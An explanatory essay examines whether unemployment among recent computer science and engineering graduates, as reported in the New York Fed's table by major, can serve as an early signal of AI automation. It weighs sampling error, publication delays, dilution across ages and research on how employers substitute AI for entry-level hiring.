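# Unemployment by College Major as an Early Signal of AI Automation

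## The statistics and the argument built on them

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a table of job market outcomes for recent college graduates by major. The New York Fed (2016) launched it as an interactive web page covering 73 majors. The edition that circulated in spring 2025 used 2023 survey data. Recent computer engineering graduates had an unemployment rate of 7.5%, and computer science graduates had a rate of 6.1%. The rate for art history graduates was 3% (Ngo, 2025, *US computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate of art history*), and nutritional sciences had the lowest rate of any major, 0.4%.

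These numbers contrasted with the New York Fed's findings a decade earlier. Its *Analyzing the Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (2014), by the economists Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz, reported that students of technical and growing fields did best. A chart of the 2023 rates went viral, and months of commentary followed on technical education, skilled immigration and artificial intelligence, according to *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organization. Generative AI, software that produces text and code on request, had become good at programming, and young people trained to program were struggling to find work. Many readers inferred that AI might be the reason, and that other professions might follow.

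The next table came out in February 2026 with data for 2024, and the computing rates had risen again, to 7.8% for computer engineering and 7.0% for computer science. *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) notes that the computer science rate was the fifth highest of the 73 majors. Anthropology had the highest, at 7.9%. Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, also lists fine arts, at 7.7% or more, and physics, at 6.6%. The high rates in such different majors suggest that a high place in the table can have more than one cause.

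### Who counts, and as what

In this table, a recent graduate is anyone aged 22 to 27 who has at least a bachelor's degree and is not currently in school. This includes a 27-year-old five years into a career and someone with a master's degree, but excludes a graduate who has returned to school for a doctorate. It also excludes graduates under 22. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), which quotes the statistic, opens with Irene Chang, a 21-year-old who finished an engineering degree in May 2026 and had sent about 450 applications without an offer.

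The table also groups people by what they studied, regardless of their current job. A computer science graduate who teaches mathematics stays in the computer science row. The mismatch is larger in the other direction, as EIG estimates that only about 30% of workers in computer occupations majored in computer and information science. The unemployment rates for computer science graduates and for programmers therefore measure different things, though commentators often treat them as interchangeable.

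The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines people as employed if they did any work for pay or profit in the survey week, including part-time and temporary work. People are unemployed if they had no job, actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and could have started work. Reading job advertisements without answering any does not count as actively looking. The employed and the unemployed make up the labor force, and everyone else is outside it.

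The United States has no official measure of underemployment because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, it is difficult to find objective criteria that a monthly household survey could apply. The New York Fed therefore uses its own measure, which counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically does not require a degree, based on a Labor Department survey of the education each occupation requires.

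The three measures are simple fractions with different denominators:

- Unemployment rate = people looking for work ÷ (people working + people looking)
- Employment-to-population ratio = people working ÷ everyone in the group
- Underemployment rate = graduates in jobs that usually need no degree ÷ graduates working

In an invented group of 100 graduates, 85 have jobs, 34 of them in work such as waiting tables that usually doesn't require a degree. Five are looking for work, and ten are neither working nor looking. The unemployment rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. The employment-to-population ratio is 85%, and underemployment is 34 out of 85, or 40%. If three of the five job seekers gave up looking or took jobs in a café, the unemployment rate would fall to about 2%.

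| | Working | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio | Underemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85 | 5 | 10 | 5.6% | 85% | 40% |
| Three give up looking | 85 | 2 | 13 | 2.3% | 85% | 40% |
| Three take café jobs | 88 | 2 | 10 | 2.2% | 88% | 42% |

The unemployment rate falls by almost the same amount in both cases, more than half, even though nobody has found work in one of them. A forecaster who watches only that rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

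Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* compares Americans aged 22 to 27 with and without a four-year degree. The graduates' unemployment rate was 3.8 percentage points lower in 2006, but only 1.9 points lower in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, their lead in the employment-to-population ratio hardly changed, going from 10.6 points to 10.7. Young people without degrees had left the labor force in greater numbers, which lowered their measured unemployment and made graduates look worse by comparison.

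Computing graduates show a milder version of this pattern. In EIG's calculations, unemployment among recent graduates in computer and information sciences rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023, but 90% of the whole group still had jobs, a higher share than in the decade before the pandemic. Underemployment is below 20% for both computing majors, compared with about 42% for all recent graduates. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, whom Ngo cites, thinks many computing graduates expect to get a well-paid technology job and prefer to wait for it. If Zhao is right, their high unemployment rate partly reflects how long they are willing to search, and a major whose graduates quickly settle for any job will look healthier than it is.

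The unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but are not looking for one. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that adding them raises the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points.

### A yearly table and a quarterly series

The New York Fed's page carries two sets of unemployment figures that news stories often confuse. One is an annual table by major, based on the American Community Survey (ACS), a large Census Bureau survey that asks about field of degree. The other is a series for all recent graduates that goes back to 1990 and is updated every quarter. It is based on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the smaller monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. According to Poleg's *Graduate unemployment*, the series uses seasonally adjusted three-month averages, excludes people in school,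 and compares recent graduates with all workers aged 16 to 65. Neither set is an official estimate of the Federal Reserve.

In the first quarter of 2026, the quarterly series put unemployment at about 5.7% and underemployment at 41.5%. By the third quarter, the latest available, unemployment had fallen to 5.2%, its lowest level in more than a year, and underemployment had risen slightly to 42.5%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1. The café row of the invented example moves in the same direction, but two aggregate rates cannot establish that graduates were settling for lesser jobs. The series also has no breakdown by major, so it cannot show whether computing graduates shared in the improvement.

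Unemployment among recent graduates rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026 (New York Fed, 2026). For most of the period since 1990, their rate was lower than that of the workforce as a whole, and the gap was widest when unemployment was high. In mid-2010, about 7% of recent graduates were unemployed, against nearly 10% of all workers. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, uses a twelve-month average and finds that gradulates' unemployment rose above the overall rate in February 2019. Skinner dates this reversal to October 2018. Both dates are about four years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI cannot have started the reversal, although it could have widened the gap since. Recent graduates still have lower unemployment than young workers without a degree, whose rate was 7.2% in early 2026.

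### What would make it a leading indicator

Economists have classified statistics by their timing relative to the business cycle since the 1930s, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up a list of indicators at the National Bureau of Economic Research. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) keeps their approach. Coincident indicators, such as employment, production and personal income, move with the economy and in effect define its current state. Leading indicators, such as new orders, housing permits and stock prices, change direction before the economy does. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, change direction afterwards.

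Labor statistics appear in all three groups. Average weekly hours are a leading indicator because employers can cut hours before they dismiss anyone. The case for graduate unemployment as an early signal has to rest on similar reasoning. Employers can stop recruiting before they lay off staff, so people looking for a first job might have trouble before those who already have one.

An indicator must also reach its users in time. The Conference Board reworked its indexes in 2001 to make them at least two weeks more current, because they had usually described the economy of two months earlier. The table by major appears more than a year after the period it covers. Economists could also check business-cycle indicators against a long record of past recessions and recoveries. No comparable record of AI automation waves exists for checking unemployment by major, so the argument that it is a leading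 indicator depends on reasoning about how employers behave.

### The first reports to blame AI

Waldron traces most of the stories about AI and struggling graduates to a New York Fed release of April 2025 and a later report by Oxford Economics, a forecasting consultancy. The consultancy's own summary, *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (27 May 2025), attributes the rise in graduate unemployment primarily to a structural shift in technology hiring while the supply of labor was growing strongly, and partly to a return to normal after the post-pandemic surge. It gives AI a smaller role, citing "signs" that AI was displacing entry-level positions at higher rates.

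In the report, recent graduates' unemployment was close to 6% in April 2025, compared with just above 4% overall. The firm found that the graduate rate was consistently above the national rate for the first time since records began in 1980 (CNN, 2025). Recent graduates made up 5% of the labor force but accounted for 12% of the rise in national unemployment since mid-2023, according to CBS News' *Rising number of college grads are unemployed, new research shows*.

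Matthew Martin, the economist who wrote the report, made a stronger claim when he spoke to Axios. In *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025), he called the data "some of the first evidence" that AI was eliminating entry-level office jobs, and suggested that employers need fewer juniors as AI makes experienced workers more productive. The research summary had presented AI as a secondary and tentative cause of graduate unemployment, but the Axios headline presented it as the main one.

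Two months later, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies careers and skills, gave AI a larger role. *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, 2025) argues that four structural forces are at work, which an ordinary economic recovery would not reverse: AI is eliminating many junior tasks, employers have favored lean staffing and cautious hiring since the pandemic, AI is speeding up these changes, and the country has a growing glut of graduates. Johnson (2025) quotes the report's passage on the first force, which cites research and first drafts as junior work at which generative AI excels. *AI Takes on Entry-Level Work, Leaving Millions of College Grads Without Jobs* (Ticong, 2025) also cites the report as saying that recent graduates' unemployment was nearing that of non-graduates, but this depends heavily on the comparison group. Among people aged 22 to 27, Waldron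 found unemployment rates of 4.6% for graduates and 7% for non-graduates in June 2025.

Both reports treated AI as one of several causes and were mainly about graduates in general. The popular argument based on computer science unemployment is narrower and needs more support from the data.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The unemployment rates by major are accurate enough to compare majors and timely enough to describe the present.
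2. When AI takes over work, new graduates feel it before other workers do.
3. Among new graduates, the harm is in proportion to their major's AI exposure, that is, to how much of the work it leads to AI could do or speed up.
4. No other cause explains why unemployment is high in the exposed majors.
5. The signal arrives before better ones do.

It follows that high unemployment among computing graduates is an early sign of AI displacing workers, and that forecasters should watch the table to see in which professions this will happen next.

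The argument needs the table by major because of its third premise. Without that premise, the quarterly series for all graduates would work just as well and be available sooner. Anthropology is awkward for this premise because a major can have the highest unemployment rate in the table even though no one had singled it out as threatened by AI. The fifth premise concerns the table's usefulness. Even if AI were displacing young programmers as the argument supposes, the table could still be worthless as a warning if the displacement had appeared in payroll records a year earlier.

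This argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be weak even when each one looks plausible. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If any premise is false, unemployment by major is poor evidence about AI automation and forecasters need other evidence, but AI could still be affecting graduates' jobs. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with the accuracy and timeliness of the rates.

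## How accurate and how timely the figures are

Every rate in the table by major is an estimate from a sample. *American Community Survey Program Updates* (Scanniello 2026) says the ACS samples about 3.5 million addresses a year. The New York Fed uses the version of the survey from IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that prepares census records for researchers. IPUMS USA's *Codes and Frequencies* lists nearly 3.4 million people in the 2022 file, about 1% of the population. Only 65,026 of them were unemployed, across all ages and levels of education. Once an analyst keeps only graduates aged 22 to 27 and sorts them into 73 majors, few unemployed people remain in each.

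The table still gives rates to one decimal place, and its notes contain no margins of error (New York Fed, 2026).

### The margin around each rate

EIG calculated some of the missing margins of error for 2023. The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, which is the number of people that respondent represents, and supplies extra sets of weights that simulate slightly different samples. An analyst recalculates the unemployment rate with each set to measure how much it varies, then uses that variation to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The method produces a range that includes the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples.

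The interval ran from about 4% to 11% for computer engineering, from 2% to 12% for physics, and from 0% to 13% for public policy. EIG points out that the computer engineering range is consistent with a job market as weak as the worst of the Great Recession or as strong as that of 2019.

The width of the interval also shows roughly how much information lies behind the 7.5%:

- Half the width of the interval is (11 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 percentage points.
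- A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the standard error is 3.5 ÷ 1.96, or about 1.8 points.
- In a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a rate p is the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n. Solving for n gives 0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 0.0179², or roughly 220 people.

This last number is the effective sample, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. The survey probably reached more computer engineers than that, because unequal weights make a sample less precise. EIG's endpoints are rounded, so the result is approximate. At a rate of 7.5%, an effective sample of 220 contains about 16 unemployed people. If four of them had found work before the interview, the published rate would have been about 5.6%.

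A comparison of two years is even less certain, because both figures contain error. If each has a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. The rate must therefore change by about 5 points before the change can be distinguished from sampling error. The published rate for computer engineering rose from 7.5% to 7.8%, but two samples would differ by at least 0.3 points about nine times in ten even if the true rate had not changed.

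Running the same arithmetic backwards gives the sample size that each change in the table would need. For comparison, unemployment among philosophy majors rose from 3.2% to 5.1%, according to Techstrong IT (2026), and among anthropology majors it fell to 7.9% from the 9.4% in Encoura's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*. The last column assumes that the survey reaches 1% of each group, and its figures are minimums because effective samples are smaller than actual ones.

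| Major | 2023 rate | 2024 rate | Effective sample needed in each year | Recent graduates needed in the US labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | 7.5% | 7.8% | 60,000 | 6 million |
| Computer science | 6.1% | 7.0% | 5,800 | 580,000 |
| Anthropology | 9.4% | 7.9% | 2,700 | 270,000 |
| Philosophy | 3.2% | 5.1% | 850 | 85,000 |

The survey could detect a change of 0.3 points in computer engineering only if the major had six million recent graduates, which is more than exist. Computer science is a much larger major, which makes its rise of 0.9 points more credible, but detecting a rise of that size would still require a large number of graduates. The change closest to being measurable is in philosophy, where the rate rose by twice as much as in computer science, though few commentators attributed that rise to AI.

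### Why the top of the table moves

Anthropology had the highest unemployment rate in both years. Its fall of 1.5 points could be due to chance rather than a recovery. If its effective sample were like that of computer engineering, a change of that size would occur by chance more than half the time, even if the prospects of anthropology majors had not changed.

The major with the highest estimated unemployment rate will also tend to have a lower estimate next time. With 73 noisy estimates, the highest is likely to belong to a major whose true rate is fairly high and whose sample that year happened to overstate it. The next sample usually won't overstate it as much. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

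Chance alone can produce a wide spread in the published rates. Suppose all 73 majors had the same true unemployment rate of 4.2%, which Techstrong IT gives as the 2024 figure for all majors together, and each had an effective sample of 220. The published rates would then typically run from about 1.4% to about 7.7%, and the highest rate in the real 2024 table was 7.9%. Real majors do differ, and the largest have far bigger samples, so chance does not explain the whole table. But a small major can rank near the top without any special trouble in its job market.

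The evidence for computer engineering is stronger than a single high reading, because the major's unemployment rate was near the top in both 2023 and 2024, and the Census Bureau draws a new sample of addresses every year. The two years average about 7.7%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 10% if the 2024 figure was as precise as the one for 2023. That interval lies above the rate for all majors in either year, 3.6% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024. Averaging makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because people noticed computer engineering only after its first high reading. But the 2024 figure on its own has a lower limit of about 4.3%, which is still just above that year's rate for all majors. Recent computer engineering graduates probably did have above-average unemployment in 2023 and 2024, but readers cannot tell from the table whether it was getting worse.

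The unemployment gap between computer science graduates and all recent graduates depends on which average is used. Ngo compares the 7% rate for computer science with 5.6% for all recent graduates, a gap of 1.4 points. However, the 7% comes from the 2024 ACS, while the 5.6% matches the quarterly CPS series. The rate for all recent graduates in the same ACS table is 4.2%, which doubles the gap to 2.8 points, up from 2.5 a year earlier. For computer engineering, the gap narrowed from 3.9 points to 3.6 because unemployment rose faster among recent graduates as a whole.

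### Combining majors or years

Combining related majors reduces the problem of small samples. The ACS groups six majors under computer and information sciences, and the two-point rise in computing unemployment that EIG found between 2022 and 2023 covers all six. If the six were equally large and equally noisy, combining them would divide the standard error by √6, or about 2.4. A two-point rise from about 4% needs an effective sample of about 900 in each year to be statistically significant. The six majors together probably provide that many, so this rise is much better evidence of a weakening market than any change in computer engineering alone.

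The larger group, however, combines computer scientists with people who studied networking or information management, whose work may be more or less open to automation. If the group contained six majors of equal size and AI raised unemployment by 3 points in only one of them, the combined rate would rise by half a point. The group also leaves out computer engineering, which the Census Bureau classifies as engineering, so the larger sample does not make that major's unemployment rate, the most quoted figure in the debate, any more precise. Every merger also removes some of the detail needed to rank majors by exposure, which the argument's third premise requires.

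Analysts can instead combine several years of data for a single major. Morris, writing for Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, reports that early-career computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of 7.2% in 2021–23, up from 4.3% in 2013–15. Three years of interviews give a steadier estimate but make it harder to date any change, and almost two-thirds of the later period had passed before ChatGPT came out. Georgetown's 7.2% is higher than the New York Fed's 6.1% for 2023, even though Georgetown's period includes 2022, when EIG found unemployment in computing below 4%. The two organizations are probably counting different groups, so joining their figures into one series could show a trend that never happened.

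### How old the answers are

The Census Bureau collects ACS responses throughout the year and publishes summary tables the following autumn. These tables do not combine detailed major, age and employment status in the way the New York Fed needs, so it has to wait for the microdata, a file of anonymous individual records.

| Stage | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | January to December 2024 | January to December 2025 |
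| Summary tables | September 11, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
| Individual records | December 4, 2025 | No date announced by early December 2026 |
| New York Fed table by major | February 4, 2026 | Waiting for the records |

The answers behind the 2024 table were thus 14 to 25 months old when it came out. It is still the latest edition in December 2026, and the answers are now two to three years old. The 2023 answers behind the viral chart date from ChatGPT's first 13 months. AI agents, programs that carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, spread in 2025 and 2026, after both sets of answers were collected. The table therefore cannot yet show whether agents are replacing junior programmers, and the modest changes in the 2024 edition are not evidence that agents have had no effect.

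Two unusual events have lengthened the delay. In the user forum thread *2024 ACS 1YR PUMS release*, IPUMS staff said they expected the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025 to hold up the 2024 records. Then, in June 2026, the Department of Commerce changed the rules that protect respondents' privacy. In August, the Census Bureau (2026) could not give a date for the 2025 summary tables because it was still looking for methods that complied with the new rules. It published the tables at the end of October.

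The Census Bureau has not yet released the individual records for 2025, so there are no public unemployment rates by major for that year. In October the Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the release schedule listed the records as "TBD", and IPUMS USA confirmed in early December that the bureau had announced no date. The Census Bureau (2026) plans to publish five-year tables for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027, but these will combine 2025 with the four earlier years. The New York Fed usually updates its table in February, but the next edition can cover 2025 only if the records are released in time.

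Comparisons between the 2024 and 2025 figures will need care. The 2025 questionnaire has modified questions on educational attainment and the labor force, according to Scanniello. These questions determine who counts as a graduate and who counts as unemployed, so some of the difference between the years may come from the new wording.

The privacy rules could also reduce the detail available. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the order bans "noise infusion", which means making random changes to data so that nobody can identify a respondent. The preferred method is now to publish less detail, for example by grouping ages into ranges, and the bureau may withhold data as a last resort. It expects the ACS to move to the new methods gradually, by 2029, and the 2024 data are unaffected. Mark Mather of the Population Reference Bureau, a nonprofit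 research organization, wrote in *ACS Data Delay* (Jarosz, 2026), a thread for users of the survey, that some loss of detail seemed unavoidable and would probably be greatest for small places and small groups. Recent graduates in a single major are a small group. If the bureau merged some majors, or published ages only as 20 to 24 and 25 to 29, the New York Fed could not reproduce its current table.

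### How a shock to new graduates gets diluted

Even a prompt and precise table would show only a small rise when unemployment jumps among new graduates, because it averages them with people up to 27. If the six ages are equally represented and AI adds 6 percentage points to unemployment among only the newest sixth, the published rate rises by 6 ÷ 6 = 1 point. For a class that graduates in May, the rise in that year's table is about 0.6 points, because the survey can count its members as graduates only from about June, in seven of the twelve months of interviews.

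The margin of error and the small share of new graduates in the data make early detection almost impossible in a small major. The computer engineering rate has to change by about 5 points to stand out from noise. If the whole change came from the newest sixth of graduates, their unemployment rate would have to rise by 30 points, for example from 10% to 40%, which people would notice without these figures.

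If each new class suffers the same 6-point shock and earlier classes do not recover, the published rate will be 2 points higher in the second year and 6 points higher in the sixth. In practice, many graduates who struggle at first later find jobs. Georgetown CEW (2025) found that by their late twenties, workers with a bachelor's degree have lower unemployment than any other education group, and these older graduates hold the average down. The published rate might therefore be a lagging indicator, still rising several years after employers cut back.

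Looking only at the youngest graduates would remove the dilution, but it would make the sampling error much larger. One-sixth of an effective sample of 220 is about 37 people. At an unemployment rate of 7.5%, the margin of error would be more than 8 percentage points either way. Universities' surveys of each graduating class avoid this trade-off, though they have other weaknesses.

The dilution is milder if AI also puts 25- and 26-year-olds out of work, because more of the group is affected. But the early-warning argument depends on employers cutting recruitment first. In that case, the first year's damage falls mostly on the newest graduates, whose unemployment is least visible in the table.

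### People with jobs and people outside the rate

The unemployment rate leaves out graduates who give up looking or settle for unrelated work. The table also excludes students, so it doesn't count a computer science graduate who can't find a job and starts a master's degree. This exclusion affects comparisons between majors. Techstrong IT notes that an unusually high share of philosophy graduates go on to further study, so part of the difference between the unemployment rates for philosophy and computer science may reflect who stays in education.

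EIG's employment figures provide a partial check for 2023. The share of recent computer and information science graduates with jobs was 90%, down by more than 1% from 2022 and statistically indistinguishable from 2021. With unemployment just under 6%, the rounded figures imply that of every 100 such graduates, about 90 were working, 6 were looking for work and 4 were doing neither, so large numbers cannot have given up on work. In 2022 the split was roughly 91, 4 and 5. About half of the increase in the number looking for work matches a fall in employment, and the other half matches a fall in the number outside the labor force. These are small differences between rounded estimates, but they suggest that the rise in the unemployment rate overstated the loss of jobs.

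Nine out of ten people in the group had jobs, so they were not being shut out of work in large numbers. This weakens the alarming reading of the viral chart, which was about 2023. But the employment figure does not show whether those jobs used the degree. Like the unemployment rate, it also includes people hired years earlier, so it could mask a bad year for the class of 2023.

EIG's figures by major also stop at the 2023 survey. EIG thought the prospects of young computing graduates had probably worsened since then, given the layoffs at large technology firms in 2023 and 2024. For more recent data, it used the monthly CPS, which records occupation but not major. Among graduates aged 22 to 27, job growth in computer occupations stopped for much of 2023 and 2024 and may have picked up again over the following year. Over the five years after 2019, employment in these occupations still grew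 four times as fast as young graduates' employment overall, the same ratio as in the five years before. EIG warns that these estimates are also highly uncertain. Researchers could use the individual records for 2024 to extend the employment calculation by major for one more year, but they cannot yet do so for 2025 and 2026, when AI agents came into wide use.

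## Why automation might reach new graduates first

The second premise depends on employers cutting hiring before they lay anyone off. If they do, a small drop in the number of workers a firm needs can cause a large drop in graduate hiring.

Suppose a firm employs 100 programmers. Ten leave each year, and the firm replaces them with ten new graduates. If AI lets it manage with 95, it can hire five graduates instead of ten. The firm then cuts its staff by 5% and its graduate hiring by half without dismissing anyone.

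If AI takes over no more work the following year, the firm will lose nine or ten of its 95 programmers and hire as many graduates to replace them. Recruitment stays low only while the number of programmers the firm needs keeps falling. Under this mechanism, graduate hiring depends on the pace of automation and could return almost to normal even after AI has permanently taken over part of the work.

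Some evidence fits this account. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to trace the weak employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations mainly to reduced hiring. Human resources executives also say that AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hires, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from Stanford's SIEPR.

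A firm can stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone, whether because AI has taken over some of its work or because its orders have fallen. A drop in graduate hiring therefore shows that employers want fewer people, but not why. A firm that cuts recruiting could also turn away experienced applicants and keep hiring graduates, so automation would affect graduates first only if AI replaces beginners more readily than experienced workers.

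### Standardised tasks

One reason automation might reach new graduates first is that employers give beginners the most standardised work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested whether standardisation matters to managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. In the summer of 2026, each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level employees usually do. About half, chosen at random, read that this was standardised work, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The others read that it was work requiring judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations.

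The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for complex work. Both descriptions were of entry-level jobs, so the difference came from the tasks, not seniority. Graduates whose first jobs require judgment may therefore be safer than the label "entry-level" suggests.

The survey also asked how AI would affect each firm's hiring over the next two years. Most managers expected no effect, but 31.3% expected to hire fewer beginners and 24.9% expected to hire fewer experienced people. These answers contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would increase demand for experienced staff. The difference between the two percentages is modest, and they measure how many firms expect cuts, not when the cuts will come. Graduate unemployment can serve as an early warning only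 if AI affects graduates sooner than experienced workers, which is a stronger claim.

Managers may also blame AI for cuts that have other causes. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms might be more eager to save money with AI, or they might be planning to hire less regardless of AI.

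American employers report a more limited change so far. *The Impact of AI on the Early-career Labor Market*, from the National Association of Colleges and Employers, describes a 2026 survey in which just over a quarter of employers said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers performed. Slightly more than half had discussed using it for some of those tasks.

### Textbook knowledge and experience

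The other explanation is that new graduates offer mostly codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words, such as a sense of which part of an old system will break when someone changes it. AI models learn largely from text, so they should reproduce codified knowledge better than tacit knowledge.

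In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis combines this distinction with a model by David Autor and Neil Thompson that treats each job as a bundle of tasks, some of which require more expertise than others. The same task can be the expert part of a beginner's job and a routine part of a senior colleague's. For example, an employer might hire a graduate to write standard database queries, which a senior engineer considers a chore. If AI writes the queries, the graduate has less to offer, while the engineer has more time for difficult work.

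*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains why employers may not keep training beginners even though they will need experienced people later. In its model, novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert, and they provide labor in exchange for the training. If AI can do the novice's share of the work, that labor is worth less, so the expert gains less from taking a novice on.

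Davis looked for signs of this in the wages of 205 occupations. For each one, Davis calculated the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The median was 40%. In occupations with no premium, where experience presumably matters little, wage growth after 2022 was 0.28 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure. In occupations with a premium higher than 90% of the others, it was 0.2 points higher. This fits the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements experience. But the effects are small, and wages for a whole occupation do not show whether employers are hiring graduates.

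Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea using employment data. They scored occupations by how much they rely on codified knowledge, based mainly on the formal education required, and found slower entry-level employment growth in high-scoring occupations. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for each occupation's share of college graduates. That adjustment removes much of what the score measures, so the test cannot distinguish AI replacing textbook knowledge from some other problem in graduate jobs. The link between tacit knowledge and faster employment growth for experienced workers held after the adjustment.

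A different test gives the opposite result. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, matched online career profiles with university syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that AI can speed up. If AI had made this knowledge less valuable, graduates with more of it should have taken longer to find work, but after ChatGPT's release they found their first jobs slightly sooner. The difference was only about 0.02 standard deviations of search time per standard deviation of coursework exposure, and the sample leaves out anyone who found no job within three years. The result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the value of codified knowledge before 2025, when the job records end, but a moderate fall remains possible.

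AI may also come to do work that now requires experience. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, automation might reach experienced staff soon after graduates, and any warning from graduate unemployment would come only shortly beforehand.

### Why beginners might benefit instead

In several experiments, AI helped beginners most. SIEPR describes a large call center where an AI assistant raised the number of issues that novice and less skilled agents resolved per hour by 30%. Highly skilled agents did not improve. Since beginners usually cost less to employ, an employer with this tool might prefer to hire more of them and fewer experts.

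Higher productivity can also reduce the number of beginners an employer needs. If each beginner resolves 30% more issues, about 77 can do the work of 100. The employer needs more than 100 only if the volume of work grows by more than 30%. So the same experimental result is compatible with more jobs for beginners or fewer, depending on how much extra work customers want. The type of tool also matters, because an assistant that suggests replies makes a beginner more useful, while an agent that handles the whole enquiry may leave the beginner with nothing to do.

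AI could also lower the expertise a job requires. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating the expert tasks in a job reduces its wages but expands employment, because more people can do what remains. If codified tasks are the expert part of a beginner's job, as Davis argues, the model predicts more entry-level jobs at lower pay. Computing graduates might still struggle, because they would compete with people who had never studied computing. So far the data do not match the model's prediction well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI but little difference in base pay, although wages may be slow to adjust.

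Finally, automating one task leaves time for others. The economists Freund and Mann, whose work the Minneapolis Fed reports, calculated what would happen if AI completely automated the processing and analysis of records. In their calculation, average wages rose in occupations that do a lot of this work, because people could spend more time on their other tasks. But beginners can lose out even when average wages rise, if the remaining tasks require experience. Jeff Crume of North Carolina State University, quoted by NACE, says AI is making "entry-level jobs higher-level jobs". That is good for graduates who get such a job, but employers may also ask more of applicants.

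### Employers who changed their beliefs but not their plans

Graduate hiring could fall even before AI can do graduates' work, if employers expect that it soon will. Frank and colleagues argue that hiring responds to such expectations and cite a randomised experiment with German tax advisers, but the experiment offers little support for their argument.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, analysed 1,736 responses from tax advisers, collected between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations computers could already do. The researchers then showed a random three-quarters of them some or all of a government research institute's estimates, which ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. The great majority had guessed lower than the institute. Among those who saw all four figures, average estimates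 rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation.

The firms did not measurably change their hiring and dismissal plans for the next three years or the number of vacancies they posted. They did expect faster growth in revenue and profits, and they became about 5 percentage points more likely to plan further training for their staff.

The result is limited evidence about American graduates because German tax advice is an unusual business. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so few firms had a reason to turn applicants away. The law reserves some filings for licensed advisers, and a government schedule fixes many fees, so a more productive firm earns more mainly by serving more clients. The experiment was also only partly about AI, because the institute's estimates cover automation by any kind of computer, and ordinary accounting software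 already supported most of a tax clerk's core tasks.

Firms that already used AI regularly were an exception. They planned fewer dismissals but also fewer hires, as one would expect if employers shrink by not replacing people who leave. Similarly, Rost and Stephany found that managers who often used AI, and those whose firms used more kinds of it, were more willing to choose AI over a new hire. Neither comparison proves that using AI caused the difference. But if experience with AI changes hiring plans more than news about it does, graduate hiring will fall after firms adopt AI, and surveys of adoption could give an earlier warning.

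### From slower hiring to unemployment

Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if every graduate eventually finds a job. Suppose 30% of the graduates searching for work find it each month. After three months, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, are still searching. If only 25% find work each month, 42% are still searching after three months.

| Months of searching | Still searching if 30% find work each month | Still searching if 25% find work each month |
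|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 34% | 42% |
| 6 | 12% | 18% |
| 12 | 1% | 3% |

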